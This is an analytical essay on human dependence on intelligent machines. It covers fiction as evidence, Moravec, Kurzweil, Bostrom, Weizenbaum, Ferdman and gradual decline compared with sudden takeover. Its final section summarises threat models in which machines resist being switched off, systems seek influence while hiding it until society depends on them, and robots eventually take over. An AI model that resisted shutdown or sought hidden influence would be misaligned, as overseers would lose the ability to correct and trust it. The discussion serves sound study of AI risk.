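*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works about intelligent machines and sorts its findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
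| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines turning against people |

Whether people feel each hope or its matching fear depends on how much control they have. Someone who chooses which work to hand over to a machine can look forward to ease, but the same machine may threaten someone whose employer makes that choice. In *Manna*, robots make the narrator redundant in America but give him leisure in Australia, where he owns a share of them. Forster's "The Machine Stops" portrays alienation as much as obsolescence. When Vashti recoils from a sunbeam and nearly falls, she is outraged that an attendant puts out a hand to steady her.

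Cave and Dihal's pairing explains why people might both want and fear a life without work, but it fits declining abilities less neatly because it does not distinguish losing a role from losing the ability to fill it. A weaver whose factory has closed may be as skilled as ever, while the people in "The Feeling of Power" have lost a skill without becoming redundant. The survey also records what people have imagined, so even if a fear is very common in it, that does not make it a likely outcome.

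For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Dihal and a colleague surveyed the British public about the eight hopes and fears. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, excited more people than they worried. Respondents also tended to feel that they had no influence over how AI developed. If control is what keeps ease from turning into obsolescence, many respondents were hoping for ease without having that control.

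### Whether a story can be evidence

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the best-known case against treating stories as evidence. LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) gives several reasons this goes wrong even when nobody believes the story is true.

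Writers choose events that entertain. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. Similarly, a society that became slightly less capable every decade, and then stayed that way, would make a poor film. The collapse in Forster's story and the rescue in Pixar's film therefore don't show which outcome is more likely.

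Novelists also cannot express uncertainty as forecasters do, by assigning probabilities to several outcomes. They have to pick one outcome and describe it in detail, and each detail makes the scenario less probable. Suppose a reader gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Forster's plot also requires one machine to run everything, the repair system to fail, and nobody to be able to fix it. If each of those independently has an even chance, the total falls to about 5%. Yet many readers will find the story more convincing than the bare argument. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that even professional forecasters rated a detailed scenario as more likely than a vaguer one that included it.

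Yudkowsky also complains that a familiar story narrows what people consider. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will resemble *The Matrix* has picked one possibility out of a vast number without any evidence that it deserves attention. People then treat the film as a precedent, objecting to a proposal on the grounds that it led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky admits that he once did something similar in a discussion of brain-computer interfaces. He defended the poor performance of a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by protesting that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about someone who did not exist.

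These objections rule out treating Forster's story as a prophecy. UnHerd calls "The Machine Stops" a "chilling prophecy", and admirers often point out that he anticipated video calls and instant messages. But he also expected air-ships, pneumatic post and a surface that few people could survive on. Writers had published many visions of the future by 1909, and readers remember the ones that came closest. Even if Forster had predicted every gadget correctly, that would be little evidence about whether people who use them will forget how to repair them.

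Fiction can still show that a path to decline is coherent. Forster describes people who notice that things are getting worse, complain through the proper channels, receive a polite answer and get used to the problem. If his account makes sense, people can notice a decline and still fail to stop it, so it is wrong to claim that gradual decline is impossible because people would notice and stop it. The story can show this even if it is unlikely. Philosophers use invented cases in the same way, as Clark and Chalmers did with Otto and his notebook.

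Even this modest use of fiction requires care, because a writer can hide a contradiction by leaving out the part of the story where it would appear. A story that jumps from the present to the year 802,701 does not show that the path between them is coherent. What writers add besides comfort is also informative. Forster added the killing of strong babies, and Williamson added brain surgery. Comfort alone may not have been enough to keep people dependent in either world, or both writers may have wanted more horror. The stories cannot settle which, but they give us reason to ask anyone who says comfort would be enough how people would stay dependent without such measures.

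Cave and Dihal argue that popular ideas about AI may influence how people develop and regulate it, even when those ideas are quite detached from the real technology. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal says that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, which Asimov had devised for storytelling. A warning may do good even if it is a poor forecast, for instance by persuading an engineer to keep a manual control that nobody currently uses. It may also misdirect attention. People who know mainly the film version of *I, Robot* will watch for a machine that attacks them, and may give less thought to a machine that works well and that they could not do without.

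## Is comfortable dependence a loss? Transhumanist and critical-humanist answers

In a hypothetical country, people live to 95 in good health, have all the money they need, and say they are content. Machines grow the food, treat the sick, settle most disputes and draft the laws. The machines have worked without a serious failure for a century, and anyone who dislikes them may leave. But nobody there could grow a crop, set a broken bone or judge a case without the machines.

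This example removes the usual reasons for worry. The machines do not break down as Forster's does or drug people who complain as Williamson's humanoids do, and the people are fitter than the passengers in *WALL-E*. *The Generational Long View of AI* starts from a similar thought, asking what will happen if AI succeeds rather than fails. The remaining reason for worry is the fifth premise, that dependence is a loss even if people are comfortable.

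Whether these people have lost anything depends partly on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, they have lost nothing. The same is true if living well means getting what you want, as long as they want the lives they have. Someone who sees a loss has to believe that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, or that contented people can still lack something they are owed, such as a say in how they live.

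### A long retirement paid for by robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks people should accept such a life and enjoy it while it lasts. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), he predicts that robots will surpass people in mind and body within about fifty years. As robots take over farming and manufacturing, he expects people to make a living by serving and amusing one another. Service workers can do this today because farm and factory workers spend their wages on services. Robots wouldn't, so money would pile up with the owners of robot industries, and everyone else would run short.

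Moravec expects the majority to vote to tax the robot companies, pay the money out as pensions, and lower the retirement age until it reaches birth. He calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* quotes him as seeing "no alternative but retirement", since even the best human workers would be no match for the machines. Moravec cites Kuwait as a precedent for a country living on wealth that needs few workers, and he says almost everybody there is rich. But most people in Kuwait are foreigners who do not share in the citizens' benefits, which suggests that even enormous wealth is shared only as widely as the law requires.

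He does not think idleness would make people unhappy. Hunter-gatherers in good country could live for days on an afternoon's fishing or berry-picking, so evolution, in his view, prepared humans to be idle rich. The comparison is better evidence that people can be happy with leisure than that they can be happy with dependence, because hunter-gatherers still knew how to get their own food. It also exaggerates how much leisure they had. The anthropologist Richard Lee famously estimated that the !Kung of the Kalahari spent under 20 hours a week getting food, but his figure left out cooking, toolmaking and housework, which more than doubled the total.

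Moravec also argues that people could not survive without protection. Joy quotes a passage from Moravec's later book *Robot* that compares humans to the marsupials of South America. Moravec says most of those marsupials died out after a land bridge let in northern competitors. In a completely free market, he argues, robot industries would bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford to live.

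People who are worse than robots at everything can still gain from trade, as economists might reply, but they may not gain enough to live on. Suppose a woman needs an acre to feed herself, robots can earn $100 a day from that acre, and her labour is worth $10 a day. She can afford to rent only a tenth of the land she needs. If she owns an acre she can farm it, so the danger is to people who own nothing and have no claim on the robots' earnings. Moravec's economics is more convincing than his biology. Roughly a hundred species of opossum still live in Latin America, and many of the pouched predators seem to have died out before their northern rivals arrived.

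As a protection, Moravec proposes building corporate law into the robot companies' programming, so that they want to pay their taxes and help suppress any company that turns rogue. Robots would not vote. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with failures of the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that designing the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

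That admission undermines the retirement, which stays comfortable only while voters can supervise corporations far cleverer than themselves. Those voters would have left every job in which they might have learned how to do this. At least some people would have to keep studying the machines seriously, so not everyone could retire.

Moravec doesn't expect the retirement to last. Robot companies would move some operations into space, and any that lost their parent firms would be free of tax and human law there. They would compete, grow more intelligent and eventually want the Earth. In his 1994 talk, he says such beings may routinely "eat" humans who are slow to transform themselves, reusing their matter and useful thoughts. He told Platt the takeover would be "swift and painless".

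Moravec stays cheerful because he regards the robots as humanity's children. He says they will no more mean human extinction than a new generation means the extinction of its parents. But the robots would displace people who could have had descendants of their own, whereas children succeed parents who would have died anyway. The robots would also have to be conscious to count as heirs. Moravec suggests that nobody could prove a robot unconscious if it behaved and spoke as though it were conscious. If he is right, nobody could be sure that the robots would experience anything they inherited.

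Before then, people might live like pets or like animals in a nature reserve, according to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of *Robot*. Naked Capitalism's *Utopian Robotics* (2014) suggests that the robots' human owners might also keep superfluous people, as status symbols or for services that robots could not perform submissively enough.

A well-kept dog is healthy and content, but one plausible reason to refuse its position is that its owner can have it neutered or put down. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such exposure to another's will domination, and holds that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes. If Pettit is right, Moravec's pensioners would lose their freedom once they could no longer control the robots or the robots' owners, whatever the value of human skills.

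### Merging with the machines

Ray Kurzweil thinks people can avoid falling behind by joining their minds to computers. According to COSM's *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil We Will Merge with Computers by 2045*, he expects people in the 2030s to connect the top layer of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning and language, to computers in the cloud. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* describes his career as an attempt to replace the picture of AI as an external threat with one of humans fusing with it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel says the merger has already begun. *Press and Appearances* quotes him as saying that he would be heavily impaired without his glasses, as his wife and children would be without their phones.

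People who merged with machines would still depend on whoever supplied the new part of their brain. Merging seems to remove dependence, as does Butler's view of machines as limbs, because nobody worries about depending on their own brain. More than 350 blind people received the Argus II, an implant from the American company Second Sight that gave them a crude form of vision. The company abandoned the product in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt in 2020. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that people whose implants failed could not get them repaired.

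Those users had been blind before, so they lost roughly what they had gained. Someone who had done much of her thinking in the cloud for thirty years might lose more, because her unaided abilities would have had all that time to weaken. Her supplier could also raise its prices or change the software, and she would have to judge the change with a mind that the software was helping to run. She would be safer if she owned hardware that other firms could repair, but Kurzweil's version runs on computers in somebody else's data centre.

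Merging would also leave the brain with a shrinking share of the thinking, because the machines would go on improving while the brain stayed much as it is. If the machine part eventually did 99.9% of the thinking, the combined person might outperform any computer of the day, but the brain would contribute about as much as a small shareholder does to running a company. Kurzweil can answer that the whole combination is the person. People would then have kept up by becoming mostly machine, which some would welcome and others would call being replaced.

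Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, came to the idea of merging with machines out of fear. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and almost inevitably take over, leaving humanity as an "insignificant historical dot". Two reviewers, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, replied much as Butler had in 1865, that machines are organs people have made for themselves. In 1998 a doctor put a chip in Warwick's arm to open doors for him. In 2002 surgeons connected an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in the same arm, and he used it to move a robot hand on the other side of the Atlantic.

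Warwick warned in 2002 that people who refuse to upgrade will become a subspecies, "the chimpanzees of the future", a name that a group of French critics later adopted for a manifesto against transhumanism. His warning gives people a reason to upgrade but doesn't show that they will be better off. Suppose two equally able people want a job worth 100. Without implants, each has an even chance of getting it, worth 50 on average. An implant costs 20 and secures the job if the rival has none, so a person who upgrades alone gains 80 and the other gets nothing. Both therefore upgrade, which makes the chances even again and lowers each person's expected gain to 30. Upgrading could still be worthwhile if the implant also made them healthier or better at the work, but not if it only kept them level.

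Kurzweil sees the same pressure and does not regret it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that stopping the technology would mean "repealing basic realities of economic competition". Yet societies restrain competition when it harms the competitors, as when sports federations ban drugs. Even Moravec proposes such a restraint. He would let people on Earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their vote, their pension and the right to live on the planet. This rule is meant to keep ordinary people safe from the enhanced, whereas Warwick expects the enhanced to leave them behind. Enforcing Moravec's rule would require an authority strong enough to control people much cleverer than its officers.

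### Finding a purpose when no one needs your help

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that all these dangers have passed. The machines are safe, everyone has a fair share, and technology can do almost anything that physics allows. Bostrom asks what people would then do with themselves.

He distinguishes two ways people might become redundant. In the shallower one, machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to keep fit, study and bring up their children. In the deeper one, those reasons disappear too, because a drug keeps the body fit without exercise, an implant supplies knowledge without study, and a robot cares for children better than their parents can. A retired person would also lose the reason she has today to tend her garden, because it would grow better without her help.

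Bostrom replies that pleasure alone would be worth a great deal, and that people could also have richer experiences of beauty and understanding than anyone has now. They could do things for their own sake and take on artificial purposes, as people already do in games. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who simply dropped the ball in the hole by hand would not be playing golf. Other purposes would come from personal ties. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a robot with a better voice cannot do it for you.

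The wedding example shows that a machine cannot take over every task, however capable it becomes, because for some tasks it matters who does them. Singing at the wedding also gives the singer a real purpose, which a game does not. But people can fill their lives with such purposes only if they keep preferring each other's efforts to better work by machines, and a friend who grew up hearing machines sing perfectly may not.

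Games preserve skill without reducing dependence. A nation of excellent chess players could still be unable to run its own water supply. Games also do not make people needed, as a surgeon is by a patient who would otherwise die, and some people would miss that. But nobody would keep a disease going just to make doctors feel useful, so this kind of purpose is not worth protecting in every case.

Bostrom also considers altering people's brains to give them new desires. This comes close to what the kind-hearted elite do in Kaczynski's manifesto. The difference is whether people choose the desires for themselves. Someone who takes a drug to make herself love the violin is making a free choice, even if an odd one, but she has no such choice if her government puts the drug in the water.

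### What people should not hand over

Critical humanists would ask what the people of the contented country still do for themselves. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum came to this question through ELIZA, a program he published in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning a patient's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Some psychiatrists hoped that such programs could one day treat hundreds of patients.

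In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain things even if they can. He distinguished calculation, which follows rules, from judgment, which draws on a person's experience. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because a judge has been a child, has loved people and knows that she will die, which gives her an understanding of the defendant that no list of facts contains. A computer's decisions, he argued, would rest on concerns alien to human life.

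Weizenbaum's argument is stronger as a claim about what people owe each other, since it does not show that computers would decide badly. Human judges are sometimes tired or prejudiced, and a defendant given the choice might prefer the machine. But a society that sends someone to prison should perhaps be able to produce a person who made the decision, can explain it and will answer for it. By that standard, something is wrong in the contented country even if its machines never convict an innocent person. The standard applies to fairly few decisions, however, and does not cover growing crops.

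Weizenbaum, who had left Nazi Germany as a Jewish boy of thirteen, detested Moravec's vision. Platt reports that Weizenbaum called Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who wanted to give everyone a pension, but he does discuss the end of humanity cheerfully.

Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest who became a critic of modern institutions, worried about tools that leave people unable to act for themselves. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he praised "convivial" tools, which people can use for their own purposes. The telephone is one, since callers can say whatever they like to anyone they choose. Other tools create what he called a radical monopoly by making the alternatives unusable. Planners built Los Angeles around cars, for example, so even a resident with healthy legs cannot walk to work.

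Illich supported this with arithmetic in *Energy and Equity* (1974). He estimated that a typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the time spent earning money to run it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That is less than five miles an hour, not much faster than walking. The figure is a provocation, since it ignores the places the man could reach by car but not on foot. Illich was also badly wrong about medicine, which he believed had begun by the mid-1950s to create as many problems as it solved. Doctors have since learned to cure most childhood cancers.

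Radical monopoly is still a useful idea because it describes dependence that can occur without any loss of skill. The citizens of the contented country might learn to farm from old books and find that every field, road and seed variety suited only machines. Practising one day a week would not help them. Illich's remedy was political limits on tools, which people would have to agree on before the alternatives disappeared.

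### Moral deskilling

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, applies the idea of lost skill to character. In a 2015 paper on moral deskilling, she argued that people learn to be patient, fair or brave much as they learn a craft, by practising in situations that call for these qualities. Someone who looks after a sick parent becomes better at noticing what another person needs. If a robot provides the care instead, the parent may be just as comfortable, but the child misses the practice. Vallor thinks technology could also help people develop moral skills, depending on how they use it.

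*The AI Mirror* (2024) describes AI systems as mirrors that reflect the human data used to train them. Because the data come from the past, it argues, a society that lets AI plan its future will tend to repeat itself. In *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, Lee (2025) says the book's most original claim is that machines extrapolate from the past while people can imagine something new.

In an interview with New Humanist, Vallor says that people can reasonably let AI make mundane decisions, but she is alarmed when it determines who gets a job or medical treatment, who goes to jail, or who dies in a war. She adds that while people sometimes hand over decisions themselves, institutions also take decisions away from them by putting a machine in their place.

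Her claims about the machines have held up less well than those about people. She told the magazine in 2024 that AI tools do not reason at all, and cited models that gave absurd instructions for taking a single goat across a river. This argument is weaker now that AI systems are good at mathematics. Critics may still deny that they reason, but moral deskilling does not depend on whether they do. An excellent adviser would leave its users with even less practice than a poor one, because they would have fewer reasons to overrule it.

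The bigger gap is that nobody has shown that people who delegate moral decisions become worse at making them. The studies of skill loss measured things like polyps found and fractions solved. In some cases, delegating to machines could have the opposite effect. For example, a daughter who no longer has to lift and wash her father may have more patience for talking to him. A review of *The AI Mirror* in *Comment*, a Christian magazine, also criticizes Vallor for not making clear what standard she uses to measure human decline and for giving little guidance on how to use AI prudently.

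### Why using an ability might be part of living well

University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) attributes the view that people ought to develop their abilities, and that communities must help them, to Aristotle, Kant, John Stuart Mill and the contemporary philosopher Motsamai Molefe. Kant comes closest to discussing comfortable dependence. In the *Groundwork* (1785), he imagines a man who would rather enjoy himself than develop a useful talent. Kant admits that a whole society could live like this, but says that no rational person could will it, because abilities serve all sorts of possible purposes. If machines serve those purposes for a contented population, Kant's reason no longer applies unless abilities are worth having for some other reason.

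Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, an article in the journal *AI & Society*, supplies one. Avigail Ferdman, a philosopher at the Technion in Israel, works within a tradition called perfectionism, which holds that people flourish by developing and using their human capacities. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. Humans have core capacities. They can know and reason, form moral and loving relationships, create, and exert their will in the face of difficulty.
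2. Using these capacities well is part of a good life, as well as a means to other things.
3. People acquire and keep them only by long practice, largely in the company of others who value them.
4. If machines take over enough everyday activities, and discourage people from finding substitutes, that practice disappears.
5. People in such surroundings therefore live worse lives, even if they are content.

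A critic could say that the first step picks out only the flattering capacities, since humans are also unusually good at deceit. Ferdman would answer that the core capacities are the ones that yield things worth having in themselves, such as knowledge, beauty and friendship.

For the second step, Ferdman borrows an example from other perfectionists. Reaching the summit of Everest is an achievement for someone who climbs it, but not for someone who arrives by helicopter. The example is convincing for mountaineering, where the purpose is to climb, but a doctor who flies up to treat an injured climber loses nothing by not climbing. Growing rice is more like the doctor's trip than the climber's. Ferdman accepts that people may lose skills such as basket-weaving or coding without harm, and claims only that they should always worry about losing the core capacities.

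Her third step rests on an account of skill. A skilled person controls an action, in that she can begin it herself and adjust it as she goes. A habit, by contrast, is a response to a trigger. Ferdman's example is a scheduling app that prompts its user each morning to set priorities, fits the tasks into free slots, rearranges them when one overruns, and announces when to take a break. Someone who leaves the planning to the app becomes a follower of plans, which Ferdman thinks is worse than making one's own, even if the plan is good and suits the person's values perfectly.

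That goes too far, because a cellist who plays Bach follows a detailed plan that somebody else made, yet uses more skill than most people do in planning their own day. How much the plan leaves for her to do matters more than who made it. Ferdman also relies on evidence that AI is already eroding people's abilities, including the Polish endoscopy study, and that evidence is more mixed than she suggests.

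The fourth step resembles the fear of broad deskilling, since one assistant could replace practice at many things at once. Ferdman adds that users have little reason to look elsewhere because the assistant is always available. She doesn't blame them, since only "virtuous superheroes", another philosopher's phrase, could resist by willpower. She wants designers to build assistants that surprise people, limit session length and encourage users to manage without help.

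She also grants that handing over some planning does no harm if it lets a person use her capacities elsewhere. Suppose the people of the contented country bring up their own children, argue about how to live, write songs and stay loyal to difficult friends. They use every capacity on Ferdman's list, so her argument gives little reason to object to their lives, although none of them can set a bone. It gives strong reason to object if machines also write the songs, settle the arguments and smooth over the friendships, though the people might report being just as content.

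### Whether this imposes one ideal of life

Many people do not want to develop their capacities further. A man who has worked hard for forty years may want to fish, watch television and let a machine do his taxes, and it is not obvious that a philosopher is entitled to call his life impoverished. This objection is stronger when the state is involved. A summary of a talk by Ferdman calls for "a political morality that regulates against 'capacity-hostile' AI environments". Such regulation could take away a product the man likes in order to promote an ideal he does not share.

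One reply is that people's ideals depend on their surroundings. Ferdman argues that people learn to value a capacity by practising it, so those who have never practised it cannot know what they are missing. She has a point, but it also counts against the critics, who may overrate effort because they grew up in societies that praise it. Mill suggested asking people who have experienced both ways of life. The first generation to hand its work to machines could answer, but their great-grandchildren could not, and would probably say they were happy as they were. *Technology will destroy human nature* gives the example of fish that lose their sight over thousands of years in a dark cave. These fish are not obviously badly off, but they could no longer live anywhere else.

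One reply concerns children and does not depend on any ideal of effort. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off choices before the children are old enough to make them. Pupils who learn to reason and write without machines can choose to stop at eighteen, but a school that never teaches them this has made the choice for them. This argument justifies much of what critical humanists want for the young, but it gives the state no reason to interfere with an adult who would rather go fishing.

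### Depending on machines and depending on people

Dependence may be nothing to regret. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), complained that philosophers usually write as if people were always healthy adults. Everyone begins life helpless, most people end it needing care, and illness or injury can make anyone dependent. MacIntyre thought people need virtues for depending on others, including the ability to receive help gracefully. Vallor cites the book with approval, but Comment points out that she also takes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset the idea that humans make themselves. A person who wants to make herself will resent the dependence that MacIntyre thought people should learn to handle well.

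Writers on care and disability go further. The philosopher Eva Kittay's daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and needs help with almost everything. Kittay has argued since *Love's Labor* (1999) that a theory that ranks lives by rational achievement misdescribes Sesha, who loves music and gives and receives great affection. This is a problem for Ferdman, who writes that impoverished capacities diminish people as humans. Ferdman could reply that Sesha uses her social capacities fully. Ferdman could also say that she is criticising surroundings that stunt people, not people who have less to develop. The second reply is fair, but the word "diminish" makes it hard to separate criticism of the surroundings from criticism of the people.

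Disabled activists have also changed what independence means. Ed Roberts, who was almost completely paralysed by polio, helped found the Center for Independent Living in Berkeley, California, in 1972. Its founders measured independence by how much control people had over their lives, not by how many tasks they could do without help. Someone who needs an assistant to get dressed, but decides when to get up and what to wear, is independent in this sense. By this measure, the people of the contented country would be independent if they really directed their machines, and Moravec's pensioners would lose their independence once they could no longer supervise theirs.

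For some tasks, it is better to depend on a machine than on a person. A machine does not get tired or resentful, and it cannot humiliate the person it is washing. Many wheelchair users would rather steer a powered chair than wait for somebody to push them. Having to ask a stranger for help using the toilet can be humiliating, and critical humanists who mourn every task that passes from a person to a machine have probably not experienced this.

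But people who depend on other people usually have something to give in return. A patient needs a nurse, who in turn needs her wages and perhaps some thanks. If she treats patients cruelly, they or their families can complain to people who will one day need nursing too. Butler's machines also depended on people, but users would have nothing to withhold from a machine that didn't depend on people. Most machines today belong to companies that need customers, so a user has some power while she can pay and can go elsewhere. Someone living on a pension from the robot industries would have less power, because her money would come from the companies she was paying.

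Ferdman adds that friends come to know and trust each other by giving each other advice. An assistant may give better advice, but it has no shared history with its user and, she argues, cannot care how things turn out. This difference matters even if the advice is perfect, although someone with no friend to ask does not lose a friendship by asking a machine.

The comparison with disability also assumes that somebody else has the ability. A man who cannot cook can rely on his wife, and if she dies he can hire a cook or take lessons. In every form of human dependence that MacIntyre and Kittay describe, someone involved has the skill, but in the contented country nobody does. Each person there is no more helpless than a modern city-dweller who has never grown a potato, except that the city-dweller can still find a farmer.

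## Gradual decline compared with sudden takeover

The people of the contented country never lost a fight with their machines. In the more familiar kind of AI disaster, a machine becomes far more capable than humans and quickly seizes control of society against their will. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, summarises the usual argument for expecting this, which is that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and power would help it reach that goal. Chin adds that people who argue this way seldom spell out the physical steps to catastrophe, and claim instead that catastrophe is the default outcome once a superintelligent machine exists.

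| | Gradual decline | Sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Machine intent | None needed; every machine may do what its users ask | The machine pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want |
| Speed | Years to generations | Days to months once it begins |
| Warning signs | Many, but each is small and may have a harmless explanation | Perhaps none, if the machine hides its plans |
| Human consent | People agree to the steps but not to the result | None |
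| Reversibility | Easy at first, then harder until lock-in | Probably impossible once the machine has won |
| State of people at the end | Alive and perhaps comfortable, but less able, less influential or both | Dead, captive or ignored |
| Remedy | Practice, fallback systems, and laws that keep people's influence | Safer design, tests before release, or not building the machine |

Sudden takeover and gradual decline need different remedies because people have to step in at different points. Developers can prevent a sudden takeover only before the dangerous machine is running. Chin points out that this approach works poorly against gradual decline because the machines involved are useful and people want them. Most of the work has to come later, in deciding how to bring AI into society and support the people it displaces.

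Chin also offers a historical parallel for each scenario. The one for sudden takeover is the Chilean coup of September 1973, when the army overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44%, so no one could have foreseen his fall from election results. The parallel for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Traders had handed their work to these programs over years, so the crash is a good example of slow dependence ending in sudden failure. It is a poor example of decline, because the market recovered so quickly.

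### Russell's slow-boiled frog

Stuart Russell has warned about both scenarios. When *Science* interviewed him in July 2015 for *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, one of his main concerns was weapons under the full control of AI. Common Dreams' *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us--Revisited* quotes him on how AI might lead to disaster. He said that companies might chase a technological advantage, that countries might race to build AI before their enemies did, or that there might be "a slow-boiled frog kind of evolution leading to dependence and enfeeblement", which he compared to Forster's story.

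Russell's book *Human Compatible* is mainly about keeping control of machines. He argues that most AI researchers build machines to pursue a fixed objective. If the objective is slightly wrong, a capable machine will pursue it anyway and resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. He would rather build machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because they may know something about their preferences that it has not learned.

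Enfeeblement could happen even if this design worked perfectly. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, an interview about the book, Russell calls a future without purpose, knowledge or autonomy a disaster, and ranks it alongside nuclear war and the loss of a habitable planet. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. That is plausible, since roughly 100 billion people have ever lived and ten years each would make a trillion. People made that effort because society would have fallen apart without it, and grades and Nobel Prizes reward it. He thinks the habit of learning may decay very quickly if machines remove the need for it.

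He may underrate how much people learn for pleasure. Millions study chess or the guitar without needing to. But few would learn tax law or the chemistry of drinking water for fun, and a society that wants to supervise its machines needs some people who know subjects like these.

Russell's remedy is a machine that sometimes refuses to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. He reasons that people do not want to be enfeebled in the long run, so a machine that served their preferences would protect their autonomy. However, his machines learn what people want from what they do, and someone who asks for help every day seems to want it. The machine would have to give more weight to a long-term wish that the person rarely acts on than to the daily requests. A company that sold such a machine would also risk losing customers to a rival whose machine refused less often. Some people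 might still choose a machine that refuses, as some pay a trainer to make them exercise.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, describes AI catastrophe in two parts, which he calls "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang." He doubts that it will look like a malicious machine taking its creators by surprise.

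In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which causes trouble when the measure differs from what they want. For example, a city government wants less crime, but reported crimes are easier to count, and a system rewarded for lowering that count might do so by discouraging people from reporting. People notice such problems and improve their measures, but the systems keep getting better at satisfying the new ones. Eventually, nobody can tell whether society is doing well or only appears to be. This would supply the step missing from Kaczynski's argument.

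In the second part, training produces some systems that try to expand their own influence. Such a system behaves well at first because good behaviour gets it more work and access. Its incentives change once society depends on so many of these systems that it could not recover if they all failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a breakdown in which the systems stop cooperating. Christiano's sudden catastrophe therefore requires a long period of growing reliance first.

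The first part is easier to believe because people already distort figures to meet targets, as hospitals and schools did long before AI. The second part requires training to produce systems that seek influence and hide that they are doing so, and past human behaviour is not evidence for that.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event destroys or permanently cripples humanity, from "accumulative" risks, in which lesser harms build up until society can no longer recover from a shock. *Why do we need social singularity?* summarises her main scenario as a combination of manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological attacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights.

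A country with sound banks and trusted news could probably survive a cyberattack on its power stations. The same attack might start a civil war in a country where banks were already failing and half the population believed the government had staged the attack. The collapse would look sudden to someone who considered only the attack that triggered it.

Kasirzadeh's scenario only partly overlaps with decline through dependence. Surveillance can harm people who never use AI, and a forged video can start a riot among people whose ability to reason hasn't declined. Her scenario also ends in collapse, whereas people in a comfortable decline might live much the same way for centuries.

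### Kulveit and colleagues on being needed

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because these systems could not work without them. People influence the systems directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and indirectly, by being needed. If AI takes over people's roles, people may lose both kinds of influence.

Firms pay people to work, and what people buy with their wages guides what firms make. If machines do the work, most people will have less to spend, and firms will make more of what the owners of machines want or what other automated firms need.

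Culture has so far depended on people to spread it. A song or a religion survives only if people adopt it and pass it on, which somewhat limits how much it can harm them. AI systems can increasingly write, select and circulate material among themselves, so ideas could spread without benefiting people or even interesting them.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep citizens reasonably content. Robert Wiblin described how this might change in his introduction to an August 2025 interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors. Once AI is cheaper than people at everything, citizens would cost the state money and contribute nothing. They could still campaign for a larger share of what AI produces, but a government facing millions of unemployed activists might fall behind rival governments that restrict civil liberties.

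These changes could reinforce each other. Firms that grew rich from automation could lobby for laws that favour it, and AI-written media could persuade voters to accept those laws. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

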